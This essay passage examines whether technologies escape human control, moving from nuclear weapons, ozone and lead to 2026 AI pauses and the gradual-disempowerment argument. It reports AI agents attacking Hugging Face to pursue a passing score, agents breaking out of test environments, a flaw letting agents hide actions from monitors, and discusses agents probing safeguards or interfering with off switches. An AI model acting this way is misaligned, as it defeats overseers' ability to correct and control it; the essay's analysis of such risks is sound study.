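Scholars' doubts about determinism have had little influence on public debate. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out that academics see technology as something society shapes, while almost every influential American who talks about AI describes it as a force acting on society from outside. Its main example is an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could destroy nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. The essay suggests that Sanders may be a victim of "false consciousness", a Marxist term for being unaware of one's real motives, and recommends that readers return to Winner.

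That is unfair to Sanders, who also asked who would benefit from AI and proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. A person can believe that AI will arrive whatever workers want and that voters can still decide how to share the gains. The essay is more persuasive about guardrails, the limits that politicians and AI executives keep promising. People who talk only about guardrails have accepted that somebody else will choose the direction. If Hughes is right, they are giving up their influence when it would be easiest to use.

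The essay also recalls a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. It warned that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter contributed to the creation of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Einstein came to regret signing it. American leaders were responding to Germany's supposed progress, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. Governments that believe another country is about to build a decisive AI system could make the same mistake, and their own programmes would then give that country a real reason to hurry.

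## Whether technologies have escaped human control

Winner's examples don't show whether people could have controlled the technologies if they had tried. Governments have tried to stop or redirect many technologies since the Second World War, and those attempts are a better test of the autonomous technology thesis than the spread of snowmobiles.

### What would count as escape

A technology has escaped human control if people with authority over it tried seriously to stop or redirect it and could not. This definition excludes a good deal of the harm that technologies cause. Snowmobiles ruined many Skolt herders, but nobody tried to keep them out. A weapon that kills the people its owner wants dead is terrible, but it is under control. Many disputed cases are hard to classify because the product injures some people but earns money for others, who defend it.

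An attempt to stop a technology has to be serious to show whether it has escaped control, because a government can easily ban something on paper. If inspectors close factories and courts fine the owners, and sales still rise for ten years, the government has lost control. If it only prints leaflets, nobody knows what a real attempt would have achieved. Escape is also partly a matter of degree, because a technology comes closer to it the more people would have to sacrifice to stop it. A country could, for example, end car traffic within weeks by seizing all the petrol, but its people would soon go hungry.

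It is harder to identify who has authority over a technology that crosses borders, since no government can give orders to all the others. But governments can act together by treaty, and a treaty can fail as completely as a national law even when its members carry it out in good faith.

### Nuclear weapons

At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. The University of Michigan School of Information credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 for limiting the spread. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. American promises to defend allies probably helped too. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear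 weapons programmes that states began or considered, and says states abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The number of warheads has also fallen by about 83%, from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to the 12,187 that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) now estimate for the Federation of American Scientists. But about 9,745 of these warheads are in military stockpiles, 141 more than a year earlier, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and thinks new ones will probably soon outnumber those they dismantle. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and *Nuclear Arsenal of the United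 States* notes that nothing has replaced it.

None of this meets the definition of escape. Governments built the nuclear arsenals because they wanted them, and the superpowers cut them as the Cold War ended. A 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, yet the number of warheads kept growing because both sides began putting several on each missile. But the negotiators had chosen to leave this loophole open, partly because the United States was ahead in the technique and wanted to use it.

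North Korea is a better candidate. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and has enlarged its arsenal through two decades of international sanctions. Yet the government that built the weapons has kept control of them. Some people failed to control other people, which Melman thought was true of all such cases.

### Ozone and lead

Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s, mainly for refrigerators and later for spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorine from these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* notes that every country has since ratified it. A 2022 scientific assessment for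 the United Nations found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, and projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

The Montreal Protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making one of the banned gases again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Ellul thought the technological system does not correct errors at their source, but here governments did, by replacing the chemicals. He was partly right, because some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to reduce those too.

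Action on leaded petrol took far longer. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 several refinery workers died of lead poisoning, and some cities and states banned the fuel. The Surgeon General called a conference the next year, and an expert committee then found no good grounds for prohibition but asked for more research. For decades the industry paid for most of that research. The federal government began to reduce lead in petrol only in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it at filling stations, stopped in 2021.

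Governments reduced people's exposure to lead once they acted. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. For the half-century before governments acted, they mostly didn't try, since companies wanted the product and officials with the power to stop its sale allowed it. The exposure of people who grew up breathing lead is evidence that officials deferred to the industry rather than that they were powerless.

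### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge offered a general explanation for why people act late to control technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could control it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a passage that *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes. By then people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, which is the lock-in that Arthur modelled.

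CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma, because nobody suspected the danger for forty years. They fit the second half less well, because DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation but promised in 1988 to stop making them, and it had substitutes to sell. Lead does not fit the first half, because doctors had known for centuries that it was a poison, although they didn't yet know how much harm small doses do to children. Officials willing to act on what they already knew would have helped more than better knowledge.

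*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests Collingridge's dilemma against his own leading example, nuclear power. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterward, and scientists project about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. The article compares this with an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. It attributes nuclear power's safety record to backup systems and to the small number of plants, which trained operators run and regulators can watch. It finds that regulation usually lags behind a technology and then catches up, as it did with polluting cars. This works only if the environment can withstand the delay, and the article concedes that people have managed risks less well when the danger depends on how users behave or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define.

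Collingridge advised people to make decisions they can reverse or correct later, rather than wait for better predictions. A city unsure about a new fuel, for example, could convert a tenth of its buses and keep the old pumps. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that scholars cite his work much more often than they engage with it.

### Acting early

If Collingridge is right, people rarely act against a technology while it is young, because they have too little evidence. Molecular biologists did act early on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and they succeeded in redirecting the research. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume under guidelines that matched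 laboratory precautions to the risk and ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

Supersonic airliners are a more mixed case. After Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, US regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service, and they stopped flying in 2003. The ban left Concorde with fewer useful routes, but the aircraft also burned a lot of fuel and might have failed without the ban. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and companies that want to build quieter aircraft may now find out how much demand it had held back.

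The strongest current example may be human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. A 2020 survey found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with such an embryo and that none explicitly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The rules did not stop him, but few scientists have wanted to follow him openly. There has also been little temptation to do so thus far, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by choosing among unedited embryos.

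### Carbon and bacteria

Carbon emissions come closest to meeting the definition of escape. In 1992, governments agreed at Rio de Janeiro to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Fossil fuels and industry released between 22 and 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year. According to the Global Carbon Project, the figure for 2025 was about 38 billion, roughly two thirds higher. Emissions rose even though people with authority said they wanted to lower them and signed further agreements in 1997 and 2015.

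It is less clear that they tried. Many of the same governments subsidised fuel and approved new coal mines because they also wanted cheap energy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar pattern in fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe and political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate. Countries that made more effort got results. Britain has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by about half since 1990, partly by importing goods it used to make, and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. The failure is therefore mostly a failure to cooperate. A country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others.

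Antibiotic resistance is a different kind of failure, because governments can control the drugs but not how bacteria respond to them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that people who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. Researchers estimated in *The Lancet* that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Antibiotic use can be reduced, and sales of antibiotics for farm animals in 25 European countries fell by about half between 2011 and 2022. But even careful use favours resistant strains, so people could prevent new resistance entirely only by giving up antibiotics.

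### Counting cases of restraint

Individual cases can't show how often people restrain technologies they have strong reasons to want, but Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that such restraint is common. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies whose progress or use seems much slower than it could be because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She adds that valuable inventions also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. For example, Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

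Some of the restraint she lists was probably a mistake, though it still shows that societies can control technologies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a narrower class of cases, where someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them in detail. The first is geoengineering, or cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that it might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most research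 on it. In the second case, safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. In the third, ethical objections kept researchers from deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines sooner.

The report's main doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Geoengineering might benefit the world by trillions of dollars, but no company could charge everyone who benefited from the cooler weather. The cases are good evidence that norms and regulators can hold back a technology that is useful to society, but weaker evidence that they can hold back one that is very profitable to its owner. The group's wider list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has many more examples, but most are only plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

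The American writer Kevin Kelly reached the opposite conclusion, that a ban can delay a particular version of a technology but not eliminate it. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he reports finding only about 40 large-scale bans on technologies in the last 1,000 years. Most of them didn't last, and he thinks they have become shorter as technology has sped up.

Kelly's chart of how long bans last includes only those that have ended, which could by itself produce the trend toward shorter bans. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 20 years and half last 100. All the bans that began in 1800 have ended, and they lasted 60 years on average. Of the bans that began in 1980, only the 20-year ones have ended, so the chart would show an average of 20 years.

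Maas argues, contrary to Kelly's conclusion, that people underestimate how often restraint has worked, because they remember weapons that armies used and forget projects that governments cancelled on paper. He has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, and says that many need much more analysis. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of electric cars in the United States after 1900 to taste, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel much further, and abandoning a technology because it doesn't work well isn't restraint.

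A list of technologies that escaped human control cannot include one that killed everyone who might have recorded it. This bias matters little for leaded petrol but a great deal for nuclear war, which would have left fewer people to write its history. The absence of a catastrophic escape so far is therefore weaker evidence of control than it seems.

### The AI pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They warned that competition put every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to pace the whole industry did not exist. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. If people this senior thought they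 could not slow the industry, Winner's doubts about who is in charge deserve serious attention.

Anthropic had already yielded to this pressure in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the best evidence in this episode for the autonomy thesis, because a company that had wanted to bind itself in advance decided that doing so would put it at too great a disadvantage.

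OpenAI nevertheless stopped parts of its work three times that summer and autumn. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some research uses of its most advanced models, and it later wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it announced a two-week pause in reward-based training of the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued.

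The third pause followed a September incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after repairs. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

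OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, the company had released Astra 6.2 by late November. This looks like Kelly's pattern, in which one version is delayed and the next arrives. But the delay was useful if the later model was safer, which a company can find out only by testing it.

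These pauses show that a company can stop and restart its own training when it chooses, but not that anyone can slow the industry. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Later that month, President Trump, who has more power than any of them to hold all American companies to one pace, said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

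The companies have since gone further. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time. He also called for a federal law because he thought only that would make every company comply.

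OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people. The company had already suggested that laboratories publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so everyone could see how fast the others were improving. Perplexity would miss some progress, because training by reward can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

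A six-week delay is a small sacrifice, and Anthropic could afford it because it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Still, the delay counts against the strongest reading of its decision in February, because Anthropic paused even though competition had made it unwilling to promise that it would.

Nobody has yet done the test that the definition of escape requires for the AI industry as a whole. The executives who say they want a slower pace have no authority over their rivals, and the president has declined to use his. He, Congress or a later president could reverse that decision. If fear of falling behind China explains it, Dafoe's account of rivalry applies, and an agreement that each country could verify would make slowing down less of a disadvantage. Evidence of escape would be AI advancing as fast as before even after governments had ordered the laboratories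 to slow down and sent inspectors to their data centres.

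## How a system out of control differs from a machine with goals

When a company can't stop one of its AI agents, the agent has artifact-level autonomy. When a government can't slow the AI industry as a whole, the autonomy is system-level, and this could happen even if every agent obeyed its user. The two kinds are logically independent, because there are examples of each alone, both together and neither.

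| Autonomy | Example | Where the goal resides | What losing control looks like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A hammer | In the person using it | It slips, or somebody steals it | Put it down, repair it or lock it away |
| Machine only | An AI agent confined to a test | In its task and in whatever its training rewarded | It gets round its limits or pursues something other than its task | End the test, restrict the agent's access, retrain the model |
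| System only | Car-dependent cities | In no single place, since drivers, carmakers and planners each have their own goals | People who want to live without cars can't | Public transport, different town planning, laws that bind everyone |
| Both | AI agents that competing firms feel bound to deploy | In the agents and in the firms | A firm finds its agents doing harm but can't afford to withdraw them | Fix the agents and set limits that apply to every competitor |

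The two problems need different remedies and different kinds of investigation. A car that drove itself perfectly would not bring back a shop that had moved out of town, and better bus service would not stop a program from cheating. When an agent breaks out of a test, investigators can look for when it happened and read the agent's messages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as involving many agents and no single defining event. It predicts that much of the response will consist of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

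### Living machines in fiction and in computers

Winner noticed that writers often depict a system out of control as a machine that has come to life. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's "The Artist of the Beautiful", an inventor builds a mechanical butterfly and says it is alive because it has absorbed his being. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people live underground and depend on a Machine for everything, and their bodies and minds have shrunk from disuse. Winner read such machines as symbols of human powers that people have handed over to artifacts. He faulted bad science fiction films for treating the machine's life as something that arose by itself.

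On this reading, Forster's Machine does not need goals of its own. The story also shows why an off switch does not solve the problem of dependence, since the people underground die when the Machine breaks down.

Winner found that many of these stories assume people lose whatever they put into a machine. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, engineers record the movements of the machinist Rudy Hertz, who is proud that they chose him, and then use the recording to replace him. Copying a skill doesn't remove it, though. Hertz can still do the work as well as before, but his employer no longer needs him.

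Winner also considered a literal machine. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, commenting on Samuel's views, accepted that reliable computers do only what people instruct them to do, but denied that the programmer therefore knows everything that will follow. He argued that programmers may set up a program that evolves in ways they can't understand, and so don't deserve full responsibility or credit for what it does. Winner asked what would stop such a program from becoming lethal. The programmer could not stop it, and on Minsky's account would not be fully responsible for the harm.

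Winner raised the problem of incomprehensible programs in his discussion of large organisations, just after the excuses of Eichmann and Calley, so he saw such programs as one more way for responsibility to disappear. A court can still make a company pay for what its program did, as happened to Air Canada. That decides who is responsible for the harm but doesn't stop a program while it is running. Winner recognised the danger of a machine that acts unpredictably, but hardly any of his evidence for autonomous technology depends on it.

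### Heystee's case that control is already lost

Heystee uses Ellul to argue that people who warn about rogue AI misunderstand the danger. His main examples are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation. Bostrom imagined an AI system that turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory because its goal is to make paperclips.

Heystee thinks these warnings make three errors. First, they look for a particular machine that somebody could confine or switch off, although the pursuit of efficiency runs through the whole of society. Second, they assume that people can steer the development of AI. He thinks each technique arises to solve problems that earlier ones created. For example, he attributes image recognition and language processing to the need to handle ever more data, and he expects calls for a pause to have little effect.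 Third, they place the loss of control in the future, but Ellul thought it had already happened.

Heystee doesn't call technique "rogue", because a rogue machine frustrates people and they notice. Schools and workplaces teach people to want what technique can supply, so people cooperate with it willingly.

He also concedes that a rogue superintelligence might threaten humanity, and defers to the experts on how likely that is. If both dangers are real, society's lack of an off switch doesn't justify building an agent without one. His prediction about pauses was partly wrong, since OpenAI did pause in 2026, though nobody has paused the whole industry.

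Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, also starts from Ellul but is more dismissive of the warnings. He calls the story of the machine that turns on humanity a myth that discourages people from criticising the technology they already live with. He prefers to read it as an allegory of their present dependence, much as Winner read Forster. The story may well discourage some people from such criticism, but that has no bearing on whether it could come true, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were real programs that left records.

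### Serving people and accepting correction

Heystee calls something "out of control" when it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to make it serve them again. But he sometimes treats the first condition as enough, as when he infers that society is out of control because it is organised for efficiency rather than human ends.

Working against its users and resisting correction are different complaints about a machine. A slot machine in a bar takes more from its players than it pays out, but the owner can unplug it whenever he likes. The time lock on a bank vault keeps the door shut until morning even if the manager wants it open, and the bank bought it for that reason.

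*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have both lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. They could be numerous and rich and still be in this position. Ellul's followers have better evidence that people have lost influence than that they cannot recover it, and the Montreal Protocol suggests that they sometimes can. The paper also treats deciding which kinds of influence matter as partly a value judgement. A person who never had much say in how her city developed may reasonably ask whose influence was lost.

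A system out of control is harder to distinguish from a machine with goals when the technology changes what people want. An engineer can test whether an agent resists being switched off by trying to switch it off. But if drivers are content with a city built for cars, they won't try to change it, and nobody will learn whether they could. An AI system could produce the same contentment by persuading its users to approve of whatever it did.

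A lack of protest is therefore weak evidence of control, but it isn't evidence of lost control either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's actual use of chatbots. It considers whether deferring to a chatbot leads to, among other things, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically the user's own, and does not treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who follows sound advice about a tax form has probably suffered neither of these harms.

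### How competition and dependence weaken the off switch

Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other, but each can make the other worse. For example, competition may lead firms to supervise their AI agents less than any of them would like.

Suppose two firms use AI agents to take orders. If both pay people to check the agents' work, each firm makes £5 million a year. If only one stops checking, it can cut its prices and make £7 million, while its rival makes £1 million. If both stop, neither gains customers and both pay for more mistakes, so each makes £3 million. Each firm earns £2 million more by not checking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stop, and each makes £2 million less than if both had kept checking. A £3 million fine for leaving agents unchecked would make checking the better choice whether or not the rival checks.

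It is unclear how many real firms are in this position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall well behind those that don't, but it bases this on AI's probable future abilities, not on measurements. OpenAI's agents still need frequent help with longer tasks, so for now supervision may often be worthwhile.

Dependence also makes a faulty agent harder to remove. If a company discovers that its purchasing agent lies to suppliers, it can switch the agent off the same day and have its human buyers take over, if they still work there. If it dismissed them two years ago, it can still switch the agent off, but it would then be unable to buy anything.

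### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do this partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of their influence.
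4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses of influence spread from one institution to another, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* says more briefly that civilisation serves humans mostly because they are extremely useful to it.

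The second step is the most important, and Kulveit and colleagues support it with history. States extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that halves wages would cut its revenue by 40%. If automation had reduced that 80% share to 10%, the same strike would cut revenue by only 5%. Soldiers and officials can also limit rulers' power by refusing orders, and Mumford expected automation to remove that limit.

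Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that killed off its followers would eventually run out of people to spread it. But AI systems could go on spreading it without them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system successfully pursues the goal somebody gave it. Retraining the systems would therefore not be enough. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries that reject the rule may grow faster. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would give people money to live on, but the state would gain power over them.

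### Who would lose power, and who would resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't explain how everyone could lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, wages may disappear, but people who own capital will still receive income from it. The few leaders of the main governments and AI companies could ask their systems where competition was leading, and agree to stop. The notes conclude that power would become concentrated in a small group. Their guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

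This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, though the difference would matter little to someone who owns no capital. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that wealth doesn't guarantee power during rapid change, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that owners would lose it to AI.

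The notes also argue that a slow process gives people time to respond, and that letting AI make decisions could be good if it makes them better than people do. But time helps only if people can still act once they understand the problem, and Collingridge doubted that they could. Even if AI makes better decisions, people need a way to take back decision-making if that changes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenario technologically deterministic. He objects that it includes feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, and that people in it hardly fight back. English textile workers did fight back, breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules,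 which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

The charge of determinism is not quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues attribute the decline to competition and other incentives, as Dafoe does, and say that people can still intervene. They also discuss protest, but think governments with advanced AI may be able to predict and suppress it.

Jedlička is right that they pay too little attention to resistance before that point, but how much resistance can achieve depends on when it happens. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work AI already does would cost their employers very little.

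## Break or difference of degree, and what past technologies can show

An AI agent does far more on its own than Watt's governor did, but whether it is a different kind of thing depends on the features compared. The table compares the two on five features relevant to control and places credit scoring, a typical automated decision system, between them.

| Question | Governor | Credit score | AI agent |
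|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Mill owner | Lender | User and developer, though training can add goals that nobody chose |
| How wide is its range of actions? | One valve | Approve, refuse or refer | Whatever its software tools allow |
| Can its makers foresee its plan? | It has no plan, and a formula gives every response | It has no plan, and anyone with the formula can work out the result | Often not |
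| Can it help build its successor? | No | Only by supplying records of who repaid | Yes, under human direction |
| Can it work against correction? | No | No | Sometimes |

### Goals, range and foresight

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. But the idea of agency doesn't require this limit, since people also revise their final goals. An AI agent that did the same would have crossed a threshold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably hadn't crossed it, because their pursuit of a passing score seems to have come from training.

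The range of actions open to AI has widened gradually as developers have connected models to more tools. Counting the options is a misleading way to measure that range. An agent with 20 possible actions at each of ten steps can follow 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 10 trillion. A chess program with 35 legal moves at each of ten turns can follow far more, about 2.8 quadrillion, but it can only make chess moves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that it is hard to maintain that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, since automated planning, learning from feedback and the copying of software all have long histories. According to the paper, the important change is that one trained model can serve many purposes and connect easily to tools, organisations and research.

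Makers have also gradually become less able to predict what their machines will do. Samuel could not predict his checkers program's moves in the 1950s, and today's developers can predict even less of what an agent will do. *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025) argues that calling a machine an agent may be a good explanation only because we don't know how it works. If so, AI could become a tool again as researchers learn how it works. Until then, their lack of understanding remains the practical problem that Wiener described.

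### Building a successor and working against correction

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so a machine that helps to build its successor is not new. But a gradual increase in that help could have an abrupt effect. Suppose one unit of progress in AI helps researchers make *k* further units, which help them make *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

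1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, one unit of progress eventually becomes 2. At 0.6 it becomes 2.5, and at 0.9 it becomes 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. An increase of 0.1 would therefore be easy to overlook if *k* started at 0.5, but would remove the limit if *k* started at 0.9.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes the feared rupture in similar terms, as AI systems improving themselves in feedback loops until people lose control. Nobody has a reliable measurement of *k*. A second threshold may matter more for control, the point at which no step in building the next system needs a person. Until then, the people who perform the remaining steps can refuse to do them.

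The clearest candidate for a threshold between AI and earlier technologies is the ability to work against correction. Suppose there are 100 places where something could get past a system's limits, and ten of them are unguarded. A fault that strikes one place at random gets through 10% of the time. If engineers close nine of the ten gaps, that falls to 1%. But an agent that can try all 100 places still gets through, because one gap remains.

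Even here there are intermediate cases. If a monitor stops the agent after five attempts at different places, the agent has a 5% chance of finding the last gap by guessing. If the monitor stops it after 50, the chance is 50%. A skilled agent will do better than it would by guessing, so the difference between a fault and an opponent depends on how many attempts the system can make before somebody notices and how well it chooses them.

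At the highest of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user can only watch the agent's activity and press an emergency off switch. The user's control then depends entirely on whether the agent would interfere with the switch. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so developers still have time to find out whether such agents would interfere.

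### The argument from small steps

People were ranking machines by their independence long before AI agents existed. *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025) recounts that the German engineer Hermann Schmidt described three stages of technology in 1954. A tool needs a person's strength and guidance, a machine supplies the power itself, and an automaton does not need an operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At one of their levels the computer acts if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless a person objects in time, which is also the difference between the Patriot's two modes.

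*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places office software on a similar continuum, from programs that follow fixed rules to click through forms to systems that decide what to do and how to do it while running. Most of the company systems it examined were fixed procedures in which AI handled some of the steps.

These scales suggest an argument for continuity:

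1. Between the governor and the AI agent lies a series of machines, each of which takes over only slightly more from people than the one before.
2. No slight increase in what people delegate turns a tool into an actor.
3. An AI agent is therefore not a different kind of thing from a governor.

The argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle about sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. People reject that conclusion even though they can't say which grain makes the difference. Similarly, an AI agent could differ in kind from a governor even if no machine between them was the first actor.

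Small steps can also end a person's control without any obvious break. Suppose an employee spends eight hours a day approving an AI agent's decisions. She has ten minutes for each if there are 48 a day, one minute if there are 480, and six seconds if there are 4,800. With six seconds for each, she can do little more than click "approve", even though her job description hasn't changed.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of this outcome, in which a person keeps nominal authority over decisions but has no moral connection to the results. It says people develop a "zone of indifference" within which they accept decisions without examining them. Long chains of delegation make this worse, because an agent may pass work to other agents that the person never sees.

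The continuity argument still has a practical use. If delegation comes in small steps, an organisation can stop at any of them. *A Capability Framework* recommends the least autonomy that reliably gets the job done. The manager could follow this advice by limiting how many decisions the employee receives each day, but has to notice the problem while there are still enough people to do the work.

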